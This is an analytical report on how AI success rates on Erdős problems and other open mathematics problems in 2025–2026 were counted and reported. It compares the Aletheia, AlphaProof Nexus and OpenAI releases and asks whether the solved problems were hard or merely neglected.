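The system resolved four problems in full (125, 152, 741 and 846), although "in full" is a slight overstatement. This count excludes Problem 12, which is still partly open, and the variants of Problems 26 and 138.

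Problem 125 is about how densely the whole numbers are filled by sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The system first settled a version with the wrong kind of density. After the team corrected the wording, a second search showed that the lower density is zero, which means that the sums make up a vanishing share of the numbers on some arbitrarily long initial stretches. Visitors to Bloom's site pointed out that the upper density could still be positive. The result for Problem 741 also came from a second search on a corrected statement, after Bloom suggested what Erdős had probably meant.

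An internal OpenAI model independently found the same result for Problem 846, so anyone who adds up the two companies' announcements will count it twice. Only Problem 152 has no such qualification in the paper.

The two results on Problem 12 also overlap, because the answer to the second question implies the answer to the first. The system proved both because Formal Conjectures lists them as separate statements. Both results show that a set of whole numbers can be surprisingly dense even if no member divides the sum of two larger members. Erdős and Sárközy asked the questions in 1970, and Tsoukalas and colleagues mention in their introduction that two questions had been open for 56 years. After the team shared the proofs, somebody noticed that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both.

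None of this makes the Lean proofs wrong, and some are substantial. But the same sweep could reasonably be reported in a headline as nine results, seven problems or four problems.

Later systems have worked on parts of the same collection. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues reported eight Formal Conjectures results for h1. One concerns another variant of Problem 138, about how fast the same family of numbers grows. A count of statements would now include two AI results on that problem, though neither answers its main question.

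### Conjectures about integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the same system on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public reference on sequences of whole numbers. Many entries include a property that somebody noticed but never proved. One sequence counts the subsets of the numbers from 1 to n whose average is a whole number, and the conjecture about it was a formula for how fast that count grows.

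Here the team did select its targets. It asked Gemini to pick, from 2,649 open conjectures, 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. Gemini also translated these into Lean. Eight were dropped because of a Lean upgrade, leaving 492. To guard against bad translations, the system had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms before it could try the conjecture.

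The system tried 492 conjectures and proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproved, a success rate of 8.9%. Those 44 are 1.7% of the original 2,649, which is only a minimum for what the system could have achieved on the full collection, because it never tried the other 2,157. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that the team's public repository contains 38 of the 44 proofs, and gives the team's private estimate that a resolved conjecture cost about $10 on average. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had resolved 30% of the same 492 conjectures with one attempt at each.

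A third set in the AlphaProof Nexus paper contains eight problems in algebraic geometry, four of them open. The system solved two of the four. Its success rates in the paper are therefore 2.5%, 8.9% and 50%, depending on who compiled the list and for what purpose. Four problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference between the rates on the two larger lists is too wide to be chance.

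### The Ivanisvili–Seven database

By contrast, anyone can contribute to Ivanisvili and Seven's database through its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. Each submission is an attempt by an advanced model at an Erdős problem or at a question from MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. Contributors choose the problems, write the prompts and decide which attempts to send in. The one to two percent success rate that The Decoder reported for Erdős problems dates from January 2026.

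It is hard to guess which way that figure is biased, if at all. People may not bother to submit attempts that obviously failed, which would raise the rate, but someone with a real solution might post it on Bloom's site instead, which would lower it.

On the site, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Community reviewers then label the attempt "accepted" if the solution is correct and somebody has verified it, "known" if it reproduces an earlier result, or "technicality" if it answers the wording but not the intended problem. Many of Aletheia's 50 vacuous answers would count as technicalities. An attempt can also stay "unreviewed" indefinitely. The rate of one to two percent was published without a list of the labels it included, so it could be a rate of new proofs or something closer to Aletheia's 13 out of 700.

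Even careful review did not always establish whether a solution was new. The Decoder's article also covers GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Within weeks, somebody found an earlier solution in the literature. Feng and colleagues still list the AI's proof among the new results because it differs from the older one, but a stricter count would leave it out.

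The database seems to be out of date. As of April 2026, most of the attempts on the site were still by GPT-5.2 Pro, and the front page listed no model newer than that winter's. No later success rate appears to be available. The figure of one to two percent therefore describes the models of January 2026 and should not be used for current ones.

### Why the three rates do not form a trend

| | Aletheia | Ivanisvili–Seven database | AlphaProof Nexus |
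|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| List | All 700 problems marked open | Whatever contributors chose | 353 statements already in Lean |
| Unit | Problem | Attempt | Statement |
| Success rate | 0.6% new, full or partial; 1.9% including old solutions | 1–2% | 2.5% |
| Who checked | Mathematicians | Community reviewers | Lean, then experts for the meaning |
| Effort | One answer per problem | Up to each contributor | Up to 3,000 sessions per statement |

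The apparent rise in success rates, from 0.6% to 2.5% in about two months, depends on which results count. If any technically correct answer counts as a success, Aletheia's rate is 9%, and the series starts with a steep fall. If only complete answers to the main question count, AlphaProof Nexus has four successes instead of nine, and its rate is probably closer to 1%. Each of these choices is defensible for some purpose.

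The lists differ in ways that affect the solve rate. A problem that volunteers have stated in Lean is probably clearer and needs less specialized theory than an average problem on Bloom's site. AlphaProof Nexus could therefore have done better than Aletheia without being better at mathematics. Contributors to the database could also avoid problems that looked hopeless, while Aletheia was run on all of them.

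Differences in grading could bias a comparison between Lean-checked results and Aletheia's in either direction. Lean rejects every proof with a gap, even one that a mathematician could repair in a minute, while Aletheia's graders allowed minor inaccuracies and corrected them before publication. But Lean never misses a correct proof, and Aletheia's verifier could have missed some among the 488 answers that nobody read.

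The amount of computing may matter even more. A search of up to 3,000 sessions by ten cooperating agents is a far bigger effort than a typical chatbot conversation, so the two rates would differ even if the models were equally good. For this sort of reason, Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the statement, tools, computing and human help together. They also warn against treating different types of mathematical achievement as levels on a single scale.

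The numbers of successes are also small. Because some successes depend on luck, a system that resolves nine statements in one sweep could plausibly resolve six or twelve in the next.

A later result shows why the percentages in the table can't be read as a trend. In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 3% on their selection of Erdős problems and that four other models had scored zero. Most of their formal statements come from the collection that AlphaProof Nexus had worked through in February. But Bloom had picked these problems for their quality, while the February sweep took everything that volunteers had formalized. The percentages therefore don't show that AI made almost no progress in those seven months.

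## Were the solved problems hard or only neglected?

In both Google DeepMind sweeps, an obscure question counted the same as a famous conjecture. Readers often use a problem's age to tell the two apart, but age only shows how long people could have worked on a problem, not whether they did. A question from 1975 may have stayed open for fifty years because mathematicians did not work on it, so an AI system that answers it has not necessarily done something they could not.

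Tao warns on his wiki that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered questions throughout them, so a question could go decades without any specialist spending a week on it.

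A problem's age suggests that it is hard only if people have tried to solve it. Suppose, for example, that half the problems on a list are easy, meaning that a specialist who works on one for a month has a 20% chance of solving it, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. If nobody tries a problem for fifty years, the chance that it is easy is still 50%. If ten specialists each spend a month on it and fail, the chance drops to about 11%.

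### Four reasons for the label "open"

| Why the site lists a problem as open | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists, but people overlooked it | 1043 | The answer is in a side comment in a 1961 paper |
| The recorded statement is wrong or vague | 728 | The site's wording allowed trivial solutions |
| Few people tried | 729 | A small change to the proof for 728 solved it four days later |
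| Many people tried and failed | 146 | Specialists had published partial results, but even the simplest unsettled case was open |

Bloom's site gives all of these problems the same label, but only a solution to a problem like 146 shows that AI succeeded where many mathematicians had failed.

The evidence for neglect is the weakest of the four, because nobody records which problems mathematicians decide not to work on. The solution to Problem 729 needed little, which suggests that the problem was neglected. A problem can also stay open for more than one reason, as Problem 728 probably did.

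### The GPT-5 literature searches

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when he noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, as he recalls in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, to search for solutions to every problem on the site labeled "open".

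A chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the search. Each prompt contained a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to look for a solution or partial progress even though it was labelled open. The prompts gave no mathematical hints. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems (in one case, only to the second of two parts) and notable partial results on ten others. It also found a misprint in the statement of Problem 1041.

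At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, so the ten finds amount to about 1.5% of the open list. That is more than twice the rate at which Aletheia produced new solutions in December. A count of changes from "open" to "solved" in those months would therefore have consisted mostly of solutions found in the literature. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through literature search.

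The finds were easy to mistake for new solutions. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. Sawhney and Sellke's definition adds that a professional mathematician looked for a published solution and did not find one, but a problem can meet that definition without anyone having tried to solve it.

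The existing solutions were hard to find for ordinary reasons. Erdős and a co-author posed Problem 339 in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has about 700 citations. The solution to Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A side comment in a 1961 paper completed the solution to Problem 1043, but most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, and the published review of the 1961 paper did not mention the comment.

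In some cases GPT-5 also did a little mathematics, so there is no sharp line between finding a solution and making a small change to one. For example, it found a 1982 paper that helps with Problem 750, about networks of points and links. The paper shows that a certain kind of network must contain a large part whose points split into two sets, with no links inside either set. Problem 750 asks for a large set of points with no links between them, and GPT-5 identified the larger of the two sets as one. This step is easy, but a keyword search could not have supplied it.

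Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed literature searches on the site, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. A problem listed as open in August 2026 was therefore more likely to be unsolved than one listed as open a year earlier. The certificate isn't conclusive, since Aletheia's sweep in December still found nine problems with earlier solutions.

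### Problem 728 and its neighbors

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where the factorial n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

Without further conditions, the question is trivial. If a equals n, the gap equals b and both products are n! × b!, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page about the Lean version, the version on the site was trivial because it did not require the gap to be about the size of log n.

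Barreto's proof of January 4, 2026, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the theorem prover Aristotle put into Lean, settled only one reading of Erdős Problem #728, which was vaguely stated. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), participants in the site's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and worked out what Erdős had probably meant. On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. The reply was yes, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof the next day. If the forum participants had not clarified the question, the count would have included a solution to a version that Erdős probably did not intend.

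In the corrected result, the gap can lie between any two chosen multiples of log n for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n. The proof reduces the problem to whether one number divides another, then checks this for each prime p by counting the carries when a number m is added to itself in base p. If m has many large digits in base p, there are many carries, and a counting argument shows that some m has enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

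Carl Pomerance had used the same idea about carries in a 2015 paper on a related question. His theorem was about a single factor n + k, with k fixed, while the AI proof deals with a block of k consecutive numbers, where k grows with log n. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied on January 11 that changing his argument should give a similar result. He then did this in a note, with slightly stronger bounds than Sothanaphan had at first.

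AI systems solved Problem 729 on January 10 and Problem 401 on January 11, and forum participants noticed that modified versions of the argument for Problem 728 solved both. Sothanaphan later derived all three results from one general theorem. The three solutions added three to the count but relied on roughly one idea, which an expert could have reached from his own earlier work once somebody asked. These problems were probably open mainly because few people had tried them, although solutions look more obvious in hindsight.

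### Problem 281 and the proofs that came before

Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, is harder to classify. Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Tao at first put it in the wiki's category for AI work with no comparable earlier result. A forum participant called KoishiChan later pointed out that a little-known theorem by Rogers reduces the problem to a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. Erdős apparently did not notice when he posed the problem that he had already helped to prove most of the answer.

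Tao moved the entry to the category for problems with comparable earlier work, but The Decoder reports that he also judged the AI's proof "rather different" from the earlier ones. Since the proof was apparently new, Problem 281 is still good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro can construct a proof. It is poor evidence that the model can solve problems that mathematicians tried and failed to solve, because the results needed for a short solution were in print before the problem was posed.

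In another case from Bubeck and colleagues, the proof itself turned out to be old. Two researchers asked GPT-5 an unpublished question about error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not cited Alon, although a new query to GPT-5 Pro found his paper. The researchers could not have told from the proof alone whether the model had derived it or reproduced it from memory.

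### Bloom's criticism of his own list

Bloom has criticized the use of his site as a benchmark for AI progress. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much people had already worked on them. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

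The obscure problems were included deliberately. Quanta Magazine quotes a blog post in which Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could clear them away and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI has been clearing them away, which is useful to mathematicians whether or not it is a good test of AI.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. A solution to an obscure one is rarely worth submitting to a journal, so academics have little career incentive to spend a month on it, which helps explain the neglect. Attempts by AI systems don't depend on that incentive and may cost only a few dollars each.

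In a January 2026 post, Tao described a trade-off between how much AI contributed and how difficult or novel the solution was. Fully autonomous solutions tended to be short and use a standard technique. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from humans and AI working together. In the most difficult papers, humans did nearly all the mathematics and used AI for tasks such as code, references and pictures. Tao attributed the pattern partly to selection, because people can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems but cannot collaborate closely on all of them.

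Tao also estimated that one to two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help, according to The Decoder. That is 7 to 14 of the roughly 700 open problems. By the end of June, the wiki had 57 entries in its standalone row. Some of those are partial or unverified, but the gap is still wide. The count alone doesn't show whether Tao guessed too low, people made many more attempts, or the newer models were better.

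Bloom's criticism combines two claims, that the problems were neglected and that their solutions were small changes to known methods, but either can be true without the other. A neglected problem can be very hard, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a small tweak everybody had missed may solve a famously difficult one. If many good mathematicians looked for that tweak without success, finding it is impressive, however short the proof.

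### Three problems that were not neglected

Bloom names Problems 90, 146 and 183 as exceptions. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers and partial results. He and Adamczewski call AI's solution of these problems a "watershed moment" for its ability to do meaningful research.

Problem 90 is the unit distance problem from 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by using tools from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε > 0. Quanta Magazine quotes the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper for a top journal "without any hesitation" if a human had written it. He added that no earlier AI proof had come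 close.

Even here, the search for a counterexample may have been neglected, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture and had little reason to look hard for one. According to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, the AI worked with ideas that mathematicians had already explored, but it assumed Erdős was wrong and kept going until it found a counterexample. A long list of papers about a conjecture may therefore overstate the effort that went into disproving it. That does not make the result easy, and Gowers was judging the quality of the work, not the age of the problem.

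Problem 146 asks how many links a network of n points can have if it does not contain a given smaller network H. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits conjectured an upper limit of about n^(2−1/r), where r measures how densely connected H is. A January 2026 copy of the site's entry, *Problem #146*, describes the conjecture as open even for r = 2. It lists the main partial result, by Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov, who proved a limit of about n^1.875 for r = 2, compared with the conjectured n^1.5. OpenAI's result disproves the conjecture for r = 2 with an H that allows at least n^(1.5+ε) links, up to a constant factor, for some ε > 0 (MathWorld, *Erdős Degeneracy Conjecture*).

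Problem 183 is about coloring every link between n points with one of k colors. If n is large enough, some triangle must have all three sides the same color, and the question is how fast the necessary n grows with k. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that it grows faster than exponentially. The same announcement includes a solution to Problem 180, which is closely related to Problem 146, so the successes on 180 and 146 are not fully independent.

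The solutions to all three famous problems show that some unexpectedly large or dense object exists, but later results suggest that AI can also prove general theorems. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture (Problem 548), which says that any network with enough links contains every tree of a certain size. It also disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931. Erdős called that problem "perhaps my first serious problem" and published a partial result on it.

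### Did the mix change between January and August 2026?

The hardest problems that AI had solved were clearly harder in August than in January. Early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that some parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result, and the article added that no AI proof would have caused a stir if a human had written it. By the end of May, AI had produced at least one proof that would have.

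An intermediate case came in the spring, when Price got a solution to Problem 1196 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that world-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed. GPT-5.4 Pro was a public model, so the change was not confined to the companies' internal systems.

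To tell whether the mix of solved problems changed, we need to know what share of them were hard. Bloom estimates that only a handful of the AI solutions before August were of the highest calibre, so most of the problems solved could still have been neglected ones.

A change in the mix of neglected and famous problems solved would not prove a change in ability, because people may have started trying different problems. Suppose a system solves 10% of the neglected problems it tries and 2% of the famous ones. If people try 190 neglected problems and 10 famous ones, famous problems make up about 1% of the expected solutions. If they try 100 of each, the share rises to 17%, though the system is the same. A shift like this could have happened in May, when the main source of new results changed from hobbyists using public chatbots to companies with internal models and good reason to want a famous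 result.

More attempts can also change the mix of solved problems, but they explain several famous solutions less convincingly. In the invented list of 700 problems, going from one attempt per problem to 100 lowers the neglected group's share of the solutions from about 80% to 65%. People would need to make about 4,000 attempts at each of the 100 hard problems to expect four solutions from that group. Outside this example too, repeated attempts generally solve the hardest problems last.

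Aletheia tried every problem marked open in December 2025, presumably including 90, 146 and 183, but its sweep solved none of those three. This is direct evidence, and it suggests that the later systems could do something Aletheia could not. But Aletheia, which is another company's system, gave only one answer to each problem, with much less effort than OpenAI may have spent. Also, nobody read the answers that Aletheia's own verifier rejected.

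To show that the mix of solved problems changed because AI became more capable, researchers would have to rate the problems by earlier human effort before knowing which ones AI would solve. The number of papers with partial results would be a rough first measure. They would also need a record of every problem tried in each period, including failures, to compare success rates separately for neglected and much-studied problems. Finally, they would have to run a January model on the famous problems with the later model's budget. GPT-5.2 Pro came out before anyone had solved problems 90, 146 or 183, so it could not have memorized their solutions, but no one seems to have published such a test.

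From August 2026 onward, Bloom's selection of 68 conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős provides a rating made before the problems were solved. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by October 29, whereas AI had previously solved only three to five comparable problems. Bloom could not have known of those 17 solutions when choosing the conjectures, so hindsight does not explain the increase. A larger number of attempts still might, because many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, and a list of solved problems does not show how much work went into the unsolved ones.

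## What have AI companies said about the problems their models did not solve?

OpenAI disclosed some information about its failures in several of its 2026 releases, but in a different form each time. In one it identified every problem it had tried, in another it gave the total computing used, and for its largest collection it gave only a round number of problems.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) is the easiest release to score. It contains an internal model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose authors had proved the answers but not published them. OpenAI thought that five of the ten might be right, according to the technology news site The Stack, so at least half failed. But its researchers prompted the model as it worked and kept no clear record of the transcripts, so the total number of attempts is uncertain.

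In May, after checking the first disproof of the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the same problem with different amounts of computing. Few companies have published a success rate for a famous problem. However, OpenAI chose this one because a model had already solved it, so the rate is little help in estimating how often the models would solve other open problems.

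### The ten results of August 1

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. Astra solved Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183, among others. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and said it chose results where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It did not say in the announcement how many problems Astra had tried. At least three of the ten entries, on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and arithmetic circuits, are improved bounds, so a strict count of solved problems would exclude them.

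OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which companies charge for.) The word "total" suggests that $2,000 covers all ten results, or about $200 each, but OpenAI could have been clearer. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post the same day, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each result, or up to $20,000 in total.

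Either way, the figure covers only the search for solutions that Astra found, not the problems it failed to solve or the later work of writing manuscripts and Lean proofs. It may also exclude failed runs on the ten solved problems, if the tokens "needed" were only those in the successful runs. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

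Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems unsuccessfully. OpenAI therefore tried more than ten problems, but Harvey notes that it had not disclosed how many more, how much human guidance Astra received, or what the failed attempts cost.

The only number of problems attempted in circulation is a rumor. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *OpenAI, updated* (2026) that an unnamed source had heard OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. Calegari did not know how close the source was to the company. He thought the number was within the expected range, but allowed for confirmation bias. That bias is plausible because three weeks earlier he had written a post called "Look at everything that OpenAI failed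 to prove!"

A mathematics enthusiast on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), calculated a success rate of about 2% from the rumor. This may not be Astra's success rate even if the rumor is true. One of Calegari's readers had heard that OpenAI also had many unreleased results, and Calegari, writing as Persiflage, replied that he didn't know how these would affect the figure. If Astra had solved 40 more of the 500 problems and OpenAI had not released the solutions, the true rate would be 10%.

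If the rumor is true, the cost estimate also changes. If Astra tried 500 problems and spent $200 on each, solved or not, the search cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per published result. If Willison's reading of the $2,000 is right, both figures could be up to ten times higher. These figures are only illustrations, because a failed attempt can easily use more computing than a successful one.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, soon said that the public version of the company's model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Harvey takes this claim from the AI critic Gary Marcus and notes that it needs a proper public comparison. The result suggests that Astra had a smaller lead over its competitors than the announcement implied, but it can't be used as a general success rate, because the list contained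 only problems that another model had just solved.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) that its agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof.

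OpenAI started by running the system on all the Millennium problems that were still open and "a few other high-impact problems". It reported no solution to any Millennium problem other than Navier–Stokes, so most of the failures in this release are identifiable. But the system did not have a fixed budget for each problem, because OpenAI moved agents during the run. After some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, OpenAI judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The system might have solved another of the problems if the agents had stayed on it, or it might have had no chance. A success rate from this run would mostly reflect when people decided to move the agents.

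A rumor also influenced the choice of targets. On September 1, people at OpenAI heard that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and the company gives this as one reason for starting the run. Even without mathematical details, such a rumor suggests that the problems are within reach, which is useful to someone deciding where to spend millions of dollars on computing. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, wondered whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt that kind of spending.

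This release does include the computing used on unsolved problems. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, about 130 billion of them to resolve Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although the real cost of the internal model is unknown. At that price, Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million, and the other $8.5 million covers the Euler problem and problems the agents left unsolved.

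The rumor turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had resolved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Willison, they had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before a breakthrough in mid-August. A count of solved problems would include their result as one success, the same as a result that a model produced in an afternoon.

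### "More than 100" problems and the 45% rate

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which it had begun training only on August 28, had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". OpenAI said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how best to inform the field. So it published the count first and consulted outside mathematicians about how to release the results.

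A success rate of 45% also dates from around this time, but its origin is less clear. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) attributes it to an earlier OpenAI announcement and cites a post on X by Elliot Glazer. The rate was not on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes page on September 9. It may come from a section on open mathematics problems that OpenAI apparently added to the page after that date and was linking to by September 21.

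It is unclear which problems the reported 45% rate covers, or whether the "more than 100" solutions are its numerator. If they are, the model had tried about 220 problems or somewhat more.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems and disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000. No company had reported a larger number of attempted problems with such a release. A hurried reader could easily mistake 722 for the number of problems solved. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*, for example, describes the release as 722 papers with AI-created solutions to a range of problems.

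The count of 372 includes partial progress as well as full solutions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the results as either resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The table applies these percentages to the 372 problems.

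| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution or special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The best estimate of the resolution rate is 5.9% per problem. The 3.9% figure is stricter because it counts only results with Lean proofs, but looser because some of those 156 proofs may be of partial results. That figure should have risen since, because OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

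None of these figures is a success rate per attempt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This describes the runs that succeeded, and OpenAI could still have run the model several times on each problem. If it ran the model three times per problem and succeeded only once on each solved problem, the success rate per attempt would be about 3%.

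OpenAI's figure for computing is also an average over successes. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000, but stress that the estimate is rough. If each of the 4,000 problems cost the same, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

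One of the model's results was a proof that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them. OpenAI acknowledged that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. The 9.3% therefore combines results from at least two levels of effort.

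The results also depend on one another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the collection cite the result on the zeta function. An error in one paper could therefore remove several successes from the count.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. If each withdrawn proof was the only one for its problem, 369 results remain and the rate falls from 9.3% to 9.2%. But four days is a short time to check 722 papers, so the few withdrawals are only weak evidence that the rest are correct.

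The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The company's announcement does not explain this and refers readers to the online repository for statistics about the problems it attempted. If OpenAI looked for problems that seemed suitable for AI, as Google DeepMind did with its conjectures about integer sequences, 9.3% overstates the chance of success on an ordinary open problem. The rate may understate that chance if OpenAI concentrated on famous problems. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems and call the success rate "insanely impressive", which would be fair if most of the problems were that hard.

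### How 45% and 9.3% could both be true

OpenAI apparently used the same model for the October results as for the September ones, or a later version of it. More training and a definition of success that includes partial progress should both have raised the success rate. If the 45% counts only full solutions, the comparable October rate is 5.9%, and the gap is even wider.

A change in the list of problems could account for the whole drop in the success rate. Suppose the model solved 100 of the 222 problems it tried in September (45%). OpenAI then extended the list to 4,000 problems, and the model got results on 272 of the 3,778 new ones (7.2%). The overall rate would be 9.3%, even though the model was no worse than before. This could easily happen if the company's mathematicians began with problems they thought promising.

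OpenAI may also have used more compute on each problem in September. If a single run had a 9.3% chance of success on every problem, six independent runs would have a 44% chance of at least one success. Reaching 44% would take more runs in practice, because the problems differ in difficulty. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used thousands of times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as on an average October result, so it was willing to use more compute on some targets.

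The two numerators may also differ. The 45% could include every answer that OpenAI believed correct, while the 372 are only the results it published. If the company held back solutions that it had not finished checking or did not think worth a paper, the October rate would understate how much the model solved. There is no public evidence that this explains much of the gap.

OpenAI's rates were perhaps 50% in February, a rumored 2% in August, 45% in September and 9.3% in October. Changes in the problems and the effort are a far more plausible explanation for these swings than the company's models getting much worse, then much better, then worse again within eight months.

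### The advisory group's recommendations

The September 21 announcement introduced a group of outside mathematicians who would advise on releasing the results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, who had praised the unit distance proof in May. They accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

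The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. On September 29, it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which recommends that companies disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. A company that releases many results at once should also publish a separate document explaining how it chose the problems and stating how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

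OpenAI's October release came a week later, and the company said it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some recommendations more closely than others.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 tried in total |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Prompts for every result | Prompts for ten results |
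| Summary of the reasoning for every result | Summaries for ten results |
| Time and cost for every result | Estimates of computing, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42%, with more promised |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looked into alternatives |

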